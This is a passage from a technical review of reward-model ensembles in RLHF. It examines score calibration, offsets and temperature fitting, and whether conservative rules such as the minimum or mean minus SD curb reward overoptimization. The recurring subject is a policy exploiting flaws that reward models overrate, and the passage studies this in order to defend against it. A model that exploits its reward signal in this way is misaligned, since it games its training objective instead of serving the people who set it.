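Disagreement among annotators counteracts the growth in scale, but only while the network can't memorize their individual choices. Training for a single pass through the data helps because each pair is new to the network, so the loss penalizes overconfidence whenever an annotator disagrees with the network's ranking.

Soft labels help more directly. If the label is that 90% of people prefer a response, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of 2.2, and for 95% it is lowest at 2.9. Only a label of 100% pushes the difference toward infinity. Hahami and colleagues recommend soft labels because a hard label is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference. They also recommend the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability, as a training loss. This change probably would not help by itself, since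 with hard labels and separable pairs the Brier score also keeps falling as the differences grow.

### How much the scale varies in practice

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, for one epoch on 99,926 preference pairs, using five losses and three seeds. They measured the average size of the score difference on 22,561 pairs with new prompts.

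| Loss | Average difference, by seed | Accuracy, by seed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.45, 1.57, 1.46 | 74.3, 74.9, 74.6 |
| NormBT (adjusts for distance between representations) | 1.38, 1.52, 1.43 | 74.5, 74.9, 74.5 |
| Batch-wise sum-to-zero | 1.39, 1.47, 1.41 | 74.6, 74.7, 74.5 |
| APLOT (adaptive margins) | 1.22, 1.29, 1.29 | 73.8, 73.8, 73.6 |
| DARM (added term for dependence on the prompt) | 1.29, 1.26, 1.28 | 73.4, 73.4, 73.9 |

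Members that differed only by seed had scales within about 10% of each other. For such an ensemble, keeping or equalizing the scales makes little difference, provided that equalizing them doesn't add much noise. Across losses, the largest scale was 28% larger than the smallest.

Lower accuracy justifies part of that gap. A calibrated member's accuracy equals the average of $\sigma(|d|)$ over the pairs, so a less accurate member should have smaller differences. With an average difference of 1.5, this formula gives an accuracy of 75% to 77% for two plausible distributions of $|d|$, so the Bradley-Terry models look fairly well calibrated. By the same rough calculation, a member that is one point less accurate should have a scale about 6% smaller. APLOT's models were about 0.9 points less accurate than the Bradley-Terry models, but their differences were 15% smaller.

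The study's main experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that scale carries information. Lin and colleagues replaced hard labels with soft ones between 90% and 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, when all pairs from one data source were softened equally, reward differences shrank to about 83% of their original size, but accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. When the soft labels varied, shuffling them among the pairs reduced the scale from 90% of the original to 82%.

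They then rescaled each model's differences by the factor that best fitted 11,026 separate pairs. On new pairs, the average loss was 0.514 for the hard-label models and between 0.513 and 0.515 for the three soft-label versions. The difference in scale was apparently unrelated to how well the models predicted people's preferences. The soft-label models' scores also changed less when responses were edited, but multiplying the hard-label model's scores by one constant accounted for this within statistical error.

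All of these models were small and had the same training length, so the results don't show how far the scale drifts over several epochs or between model sizes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much unrelated models can differ. It tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and found that the best correction was to divide their decision scores by between 2.7 and 9.0, depending on the model. Moderators are not reward models, but an ensemble assembled from public checkpoints could plausibly contain differences of that size.

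### One temperature per member

Rescaling by a fitted factor, as Lin and colleagues did, is a compromise between keeping raw scales and standardizing. For each member, one chooses the *temperature* $T_i$ that minimizes the preference loss on held-out pairs:

$$T_i=\arg\min_{T>0}\;\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{R_i(x,y_w)-R_i(x,y_l)}{T}\right)$$

Suppose a member assigns a reward difference of 4, which implies a 98% preference, to pairs it ranks correctly only 88% of the time. The log odds of 88% are about 2, so the best temperature is 2, which halves every difference. A member that predicts 60% and is right 60% of the time has a temperature of 1 and keeps its small differences, whereas standardizing would stretch them.

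The fit needs little data. In the 88% example, 1,000 held-out pairs determine the temperature to within about 5%. All members should use the same pairs, labelled by the same people. If each member's temperature comes from its own annotators' choices, the members with noisier annotators will keep their smaller units.

A single temperature can't correct every distortion of a member's reward scale. For example, flipping a quarter of its training labels at random shrinks large reward differences by a greater factor than small ones. A true preference of 98% looks like 74%, which shrinks a difference of 4 to about 1, while a true preference of 60% looks like 55%, which shrinks a difference of 0.4 only to 0.2.

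Temperature fitting also leaves the offset in place. If a member scores two responses 103 and 99, dividing by 2 gives 51.5 and 49.5. The lead is now correct, but the scores are still about 50 points away from those of a member centred on zero. *WildReward* (2026) uses a formula with a second parameter, $\sigma(a\,d+b)$, but $b$ doesn't help here. It is added to the difference between two responses, not to either score, and it has to be zero if swapping the responses is to turn a 70% preference into a 30% one. The offset needs its own correction, such as anchoring before the division:

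$$\frac{R_i(x,y)-R_i(x,y_{\text{ref}})}{T_i}$$

Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare responses to *different* prompts, because such pairs tend to differ more in quality and are easier to label. Although they don't intend it, this is also another route to a shared zero. A member's offsets don't cancel in comparisons across prompts, so the labels would show how the offset varies between prompts and leave only a global constant undetermined.

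### Reading calibration scores

Researchers usually summarize calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. Thies, Bengs and colleagues did this in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) for the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

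It is unclear what the reported calibration measures, because the appendix computes the probability of the best response by dividing its score by the sum of all four scores, without exponentiating them first. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, this gives 50%, while the correct formula for log-odds scores gives 71%. Adding 10 to every score changes the first result to 28% but leaves the second unchanged. If the code follows the printed formula, the reported calibration depends on the arbitrary offset in each model's scores.

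Offsets can also make an ensemble look better calibrated by widening its bounds. *RewardUQ* builds an upper and a lower bound on each preference probability from the members' average scores and standard deviations, and its calibration measure penalizes bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Suppose one response leads another by 2 points on average and the members' zero points have a standard deviation of 2.2. With bounds one standard deviation wide, the predicted preference lies between 8% and 99.8%. A range this wide nearly always contains the observed frequency, but it is nearly always useless. *RewardUQ*'s second kind of measure, the share of predictions that are both confident and correct, would reveal the problem. Its ensembles of small scoring networks are also trained with the squared-sum penalty, which should keep the zero points closer together.

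### Calibration after the policy has changed

A temperature fitted on preference data suits the kinds of responses in those data, but policy training then favors responses that the members overrate. Suppose a member scores one response 4 points above the other in some held-out pairs, and people prefer the higher-scoring response in 98% of them. In 1% of these pairs, the higher-scoring response exploits a flaw in the member, and people prefer it only half the time. If training raises the share of such pairs to 50%, the member will be right on only 74% of pairs with a 4-point difference, and the correct temperature for those pairs will rise from 1 to about 3.8.

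A member whose errors the policy hasn't found would keep a temperature near 1, so scales that matched at the start of training no longer match. Refitting the temperatures would require new judgements on the policy's current responses. It also wouldn't correct a member's errors, since dividing all of its scores by 3.8 weakens its good predictions along with its bad ones.

### A formula that needs the right unit

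The dispute matters most for rules that fix the size of the uncertainty penalty in advance. Hahami and colleagues' soft minimum, written earlier with a price $\tau$, is the main example. They propose using it in place of the reward in the reinforcement-learning objective:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log \mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

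The expectation is over plausible rewards for the response, in practice the members' scores. These have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. If the rewards are normally distributed, the terms after the variance are zero, so $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

The penalty on uncertainty comes from the imagined adversary. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an adversary, in which the variance term has the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises a response's score.

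In the prescription, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The adversary's penalty coefficient could be a different number, but Hahami and colleagues equate the two for simplicity. They suspect that earlier work tuned $\lambda$ in a way that compensated for scores in the wrong unit. Equating the coefficients rules out that tuning, so the unit matters, and they therefore call calibration essential under their rule.

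Earlier results suggest that there was a lot to absorb, or that the two coefficients should not be equal. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the prescription gives $\lambda=50$, but the values of $\lambda$ they found to work were around 0.1 to 0.5. At $\lambda=50$, a standard deviation of 0.2 between members lowers a response's score by 2 points.

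The normal approximation may be the weaker step. For $k$ members, the exact formula gives a value between the lowest score and $\beta\log k$ above it, a gap of at most 0.016 for five members and $\beta=0.01$. At a KL coefficient this small, the exact formula is practically the minimum rule, and the variance version is far more pessimistic than the formula it approximates.

For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $k$ members is $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and 20% for 51. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles because the later terms are even harder to estimate. They argue this without experiments, so whether $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ works better than a tuned value is an open question.

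### A test on the policy's own responses

An experiment would settle whether a member's scale carries information by comparing two versions of the ensemble. One version would divide each member's scores by its fitted temperature, and the other would divide them by the standard deviation of the member's centred scores on the starting policy's responses. Anchoring both versions to the same reference responses would remove the offsets. The test is which version's members better predict an outside judge's choices between responses from an optimized policy. The ensemble should include members that differ in size, data and training length, because members that differ only by seed have scales too similar for the comparison to show much.

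The researchers would sample pairs of responses to the same prompt at several points in policy training and ask people, or a judge that never saw the preference data, which response is better. The better version is the one whose conservative score agrees with these judgments more often. Only pairs on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and one version is right about 60% of those, roughly 1,000 judged pairs would put the result two standard errors from chance.

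If temperature fitting outperformed standardizing, that would mean a member's scale carries information that standardizing discards. The result could change during training, because the temperatures describe the preference data best at the start and may be badly wrong by the end. None of the studies discussed here compared the two methods.

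## Whether normalization explains the mixed results of conservative rules

Researchers who optimize language models against conservative scores disagree about whether these scores improve on the mean. Coste and colleagues found that they do, most clearly in reinforcement learning, while Eisenstein and colleagues found the mean about as good or better. Differences in normalization don't seem to be the main reason. Offsets between ensemble members can distort rankings by the minimum without changing rankings by the mean, so conservative rules should do better when the members share a zero point. But Eisenstein and colleagues gave their members a common zero point, and Coste and colleagues don't report doing so.

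### Seven studies side by side

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* describes UP-RLHF, which applies the mean-minus-SD rule to an ensemble of five members. Each member is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network, and an extra term in the loss makes the adapters differ more from one another. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compares the same rule with the mean. The three members of its ensemble share one network but have separate scoring layers, and in one version each member also has its own LoRA adapter.

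*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three scoring layers on a shared network protect a policy as well as three separate networks do. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) mixed the ensemble's minimum score with the score of the member with the smallest predicted uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different defence and used the minimum and mean-minus-variance rules as baselines.

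| Study | How members differ | Offset and scale | Result for conservative rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five networks; seed of scoring layer and data order | Not reported | With noisy labels, variance rule beats mean by 0.4 to 3.6 points of win rate in best-of-n and by 7 to 8 in PPO | 7B gold reward model |
| *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* | Five LoRA adapters, pushed apart in training | Running average of the SD subtracted from the penalty; no correction of members reported | Mean-minus-SD rule removes the overoptimization seen with the mean | 6B gold reward model |
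| *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* | Three scoring layers, with or without adapters | Not reported | No significant difference between mean-minus-SD rule and mean | GPT-4 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Five networks; pretraining or fine-tuning seed | Squared-sum penalty fixes offset | Mean usually ahead in best-of-n; conservative rules lead by a point at most | Larger T5 reward model and PaLM 2 |
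| Ahmed and colleagues | Three scoring layers or three networks | Differing reward scales noted; no correction reported | Minimum reduces the overoptimization seen with one model; no run with the mean | 6.7B gold reward model |
| Yan and colleagues | Five scoring layers, each trained on a different fifth of the data | Common regression target fixes both | Minimum generally beats mean | 16 benchmarks |
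| Dai and colleagues | Four reward models | Not described in main text | Both rules still overoptimize; no run with the mean | 8B gold reward model |

The table omits RVPO, which combines separate criteria, and AdvPO, which has only one reward model.

Five of the seven studies compare a conservative rule with the mean. Two of them gave the ensemble members a common zero point, and they reached opposite conclusions. The other three report no correction; two favoured the conservative rule and one found no difference. These results show no sign of an effect of normalization, but the studies differ in too many ways to rule one out.

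### What training implies about the members' offsets

Yan and colleagues came closest to removing differences in offset and scale altogether. They first trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If it predicts that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\hat p$, each member then learns, by squared error, to give the two responses the scores

$$r(x,y_w) \to \alpha\big(\hat p - \tfrac12\big), \qquad r(x,y_l) \to -\alpha\big(\hat p - \tfrac12\big)$$

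where $\alpha$ is the same for every member. The targets sum to zero, as under the squared-sum penalty, but they also fix the scale. With $\alpha = 1$, a predicted preference of 88% gives targets of 0.38 and −0.38.

A minimum over these members is therefore meaningful. However, one model produced all their targets, so every member learns that model's mistakes. The members can disagree because each trained on a different part of the data, but their disagreement can't reveal an error in the targets.

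UP-RLHF leaves the members much freer. Its printed loss depends only on the average score $\bar r$ across members:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_w) - \bar r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If one member's score for a response rises by 3 and another's falls by 3, this loss stays the same, so preference data don't determine any single member's offset or scale. The final reward is $\bar R - c\,(s - \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average standard deviation over all earlier samples. The paper gives the members' different scales as the reason for subtracting $\bar s$. But $\bar s$ is the same for all the responses being compared, so it shifts their final rewards equally without aligning the members' offsets or scales.

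In summarization, over four seeds, the penalty still removed the overoptimization seen with the mean. Large offsets between the members' zero points would probably have prevented this by turning the rule into another weighted average. The offsets may have been small because a LoRA adapter starts with no effect on the network's output, so members with a shared scoring layer would have started with equal zero points. The paper does not specify whether they shared one.

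Normalization more plausibly explains the tie in the efficient-ensemble paper. Each ensemble member has its own randomly initialized scoring layer, and the resulting offsets could have made the mean-minus-SD rule perform like the mean. But weak optimization could also explain the tie. The paper's best-of-n experiments used at most 200 samples, or 4.3 nats of KL divergence, about half of what Coste and colleagues reached.

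Ahmed and colleagues found that the minimum rule with three separate networks failed to prevent overoptimization after one epoch of reward-model training but succeeded after three. Offsets might explain this, because random offsets are present from the start while score differences grow during training, so offsets should be largest relative to score differences after a short run. However, the version with a shared network needed only one epoch, even though its three scoring layers also started from different weights. Longer training may instead have made the separate networks more accurate.

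### Noise, even with perfect normalization

Even when all members share a zero point and a unit, either the mean or the minimum can work better, depending on the conditions. Suppose five members score a response with independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the error is 0.45 for their mean and 0.67 for their minimum, so the minimum is a noisier guide to ordinary responses. It becomes the better guide when the policy finds responses that one or two members badly overrate.

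In results from Eisenstein and colleagues, the best-scoring rule changes while the normalization method stays the same. The table gives the evaluator's average score in dialogue for policies trained against fine-tune ensembles whose members have 220 million parameters each.

| KL coefficient | Mean | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
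| 0.15 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The conservative rule led under the two weakest KL penalties, where the policy had the most room to exploit errors, and trailed under the others. But with the pretrain ensemble and a coefficient of 0.025, the mean led by 0.58. Some of these reversals may be chance differences between runs, but they can occur even when the normalization method is the same.

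### Comparisons at unequal KL distance

Policies trained with the same KL coefficient can end up at different KL distances from the initial policy. If a conservative score varies less between responses than the ensemble mean does, training on it tends to change the policy less, and the resulting policy may look better only for that reason.

In their main PPO comparison with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues gave each rule the KL coefficient that led to its best final score. The mean's coefficient was ten times that of the conservative rules. Tuning each rule separately is a fair way to compare finished policies, but it doesn't show which rule is better at a given distance from the starting policy.

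Best-of-n avoids this problem because every rule that selects from the same number of samples has the same nominal KL distance. The studies disagree much less under best-of-n. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the variance rule's win rate was 0.4 to 3.6 points higher than the mean's. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the mean-minus-SD rule's win rate was 0.1 to 1.9 points lower than the mean's with the largest ensemble members. The win rates are against different opponents, so they are only roughly comparable, but most of the conflict seems to come from reinforcement learning.

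In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, a conservative rule helped without detecting any errors. They replaced every member's score with a random draw from a standard normal distribution and trained the policy for 200 steps. Benchmark results fell most with random rewards, less with the minimum of the random rewards, and least with a constant reward. The scores contained no information, so the minimum's only advantage was its narrower spread. If the draws were independent, the mean would have had an even narrower spread, but they didn't test it.

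Gentler optimization may also explain part of their main result. After 800 steps, the minimum beat the least uncertain member's score on 15 of 16 benchmarks and tied on the other. The average gain was 1.0 percentage point on the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy. They cover subjects such as science, arithmetic and common sense, which a well-trained starting model already handles fairly well. A stronger KL penalty might have preserved those abilities too.

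### Label noise, shared errors and the judge

In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the mean overoptimized only when they had flipped 25% of the labels. But label noise does not explain the differences between studies. UP-RLHF's penalty beat the mean in summarization with labels directly from the gold model. The efficient-ensemble paper found no difference even though its training data included AlpacaFarm's deliberately noisy preferences.

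The source of the labels may matter more. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues and in UP-RLHF's summarization test, the gold model that judged the policy also labelled the training data, so the labels were correct by definition except where they were deliberately flipped. The members' remaining errors came from limited data, limited capacity and chance, and such errors can differ between members.

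Human labels can also contain consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, which every ensemble member can learn. This could explain why conservative rules gained so little in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. This explanation fits the table better than normalization does, although Yan and colleagues found an advantage for the minimum in experiments that didn't use labels from a gold model.

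Dai and colleagues suggest that shared errors can also make ensembles fail in the gold-model setup. They trained proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 30,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They called a response *unsupported* if it contained a token that a model of the reward-training data would not produce in that context. When responses were compared with the starting policy's, a proxy's preference matched the gold model's 75.9% of the time for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

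They argue that ensemble members may all overrate such responses, which would explain why both conservative rules still overoptimized. The accuracy figures show that a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but not that several members make the same errors. If five models were each right 58% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 65% of the time.

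### Diversity and the number of members

A disagreement penalty works only if ensemble members disagree more about bad responses than about good ones. With ordinary LoRA adapters, the standard deviation of the members' rewards rose quickly as the policy moved up to 50 nats from its starting point, but after that it barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. With adapters trained to differ, as in UP-RLHF, the standard deviation rose more gradually throughout. Constant offsets between members could not have produced either rise, because they stay the same as the policy changes.

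But greater diversity doesn't always favour conservative rules over the mean. In the summarization experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues with the largest members, the minimum trailed the mean by 1.7 points with the more diverse pretrain ensemble and by only 0.5 with the fine-tune ensemble. The mean also benefits from diversity, because errors average out better when they are more independent.

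Ensemble size could also contribute to the mixed results. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable performance gap between ensembles of three and four members, but little difference between four and five. The efficient-ensemble paper used three members.

### An experiment that would decide it

No comparison in the table varies normalization while keeping the conservative rule fixed. The closest is AdvPO with and without reference responses, which used only one reward model.

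A direct test would combine five treatments of the members' scores with four rules: the mean, the minimum, mean minus variance, and mean minus standard deviation.

| Treatment | Adjustment to each member | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | Baseline |
| Centred | Subtract its average over a fixed set of prompts | Global offsets, compared with raw |
| Standardized | Centre, then divide by its standard deviation on that set | Differences in spread, compared with centred |
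| Anchored | Subtract its average score for 16 starting-policy responses to the same prompt | Per-prompt offsets, compared with centred |
| Temperature-fitted | Anchor, then divide by a temperature fitted to held-out preferences | Miscalibrated scales, compared with anchored |

The test needs two ensembles, one whose members differ only by seed and one whose members differ in size, data and training length. Normalization should matter more for the second. The gold model that labels the preference data can be one judge, but a second judge should be independent of those data.

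Researchers should start with best-of-n. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with a proxy and the gold model. Once every ensemble member has scored such a collection, comparing all 20 combinations of treatment and rule takes only arithmetic, and every combination uses the same responses and has the same nominal KL distance. Researchers should tune $\lambda$ and $c$ separately for each combination on other prompts, since a coefficient that suits raw scores may be wrong after rescaling.

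Comparing selections under the mean checks the code. Centring and anchoring change only offsets, so the raw, centred and anchored versions of the mean must select exactly the same responses.

Injecting offsets and scale factors of known size would show how much they reduce quality. The researchers would add a different constant to each anchored member's scores, increase the constants in steps, and plot the loss of quality under each rule. They would repeat this with constants that vary between prompts, and then with scale factors. Anchoring again should cancel every injected offset exactly, and refitting the temperatures should cancel the scale factors. The researchers would then compare the raw ensemble's own offsets with this curve to estimate how much those offsets reduce quality.

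Yan and colleagues scored a public preference dataset with five reward models built on different language models, and their measurements suggest how much score scales differ in practice. The models' average scores ran from −1.0 to 6.7, and their standard deviations from 2.6 to 4.5. The most accurate model, which ranked 95% of pairs correctly, also had the highest average. If scores are normally distributed and not negatively correlated, this model would give the lowest score for less than 4% of responses, so taking the minimum of the raw scores would almost always discard its score. Yan and colleagues proposed standardization to correct this, but did not train a policy on the standardized scores.

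For every combination, the researchers should report how often each member binds, both overall and within each prompt. When a raw minimum does badly, offsets are the likely cause if one member binds for nearly all the responses to a prompt, while noise or shared errors are more likely if members bind about equally often.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute, so a second stage could use it to test only the mean and the raw, anchored and temperature-fitted minimums. Each would need several KL coefficients and several seeds, with the judges' scores compared at the same measured KL distance.

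The differences to detect are small. For a win rate of 51% to be two standard errors above 50%, it takes about 10,000 prompts if the two versions always choose different responses, and about 2,000 if they choose the same response on 80% of prompts.

If the raw minimum loses to the mean but the anchored minimum beats the mean under the same conditions, offsets would explain the raw minimum's loss. If both minimums lose by similar amounts, that would point to the other explanations. If the raw minimum beats the anchored one, that would suggest that a member's low scores for every response to a prompt contain information that anchoring removes.
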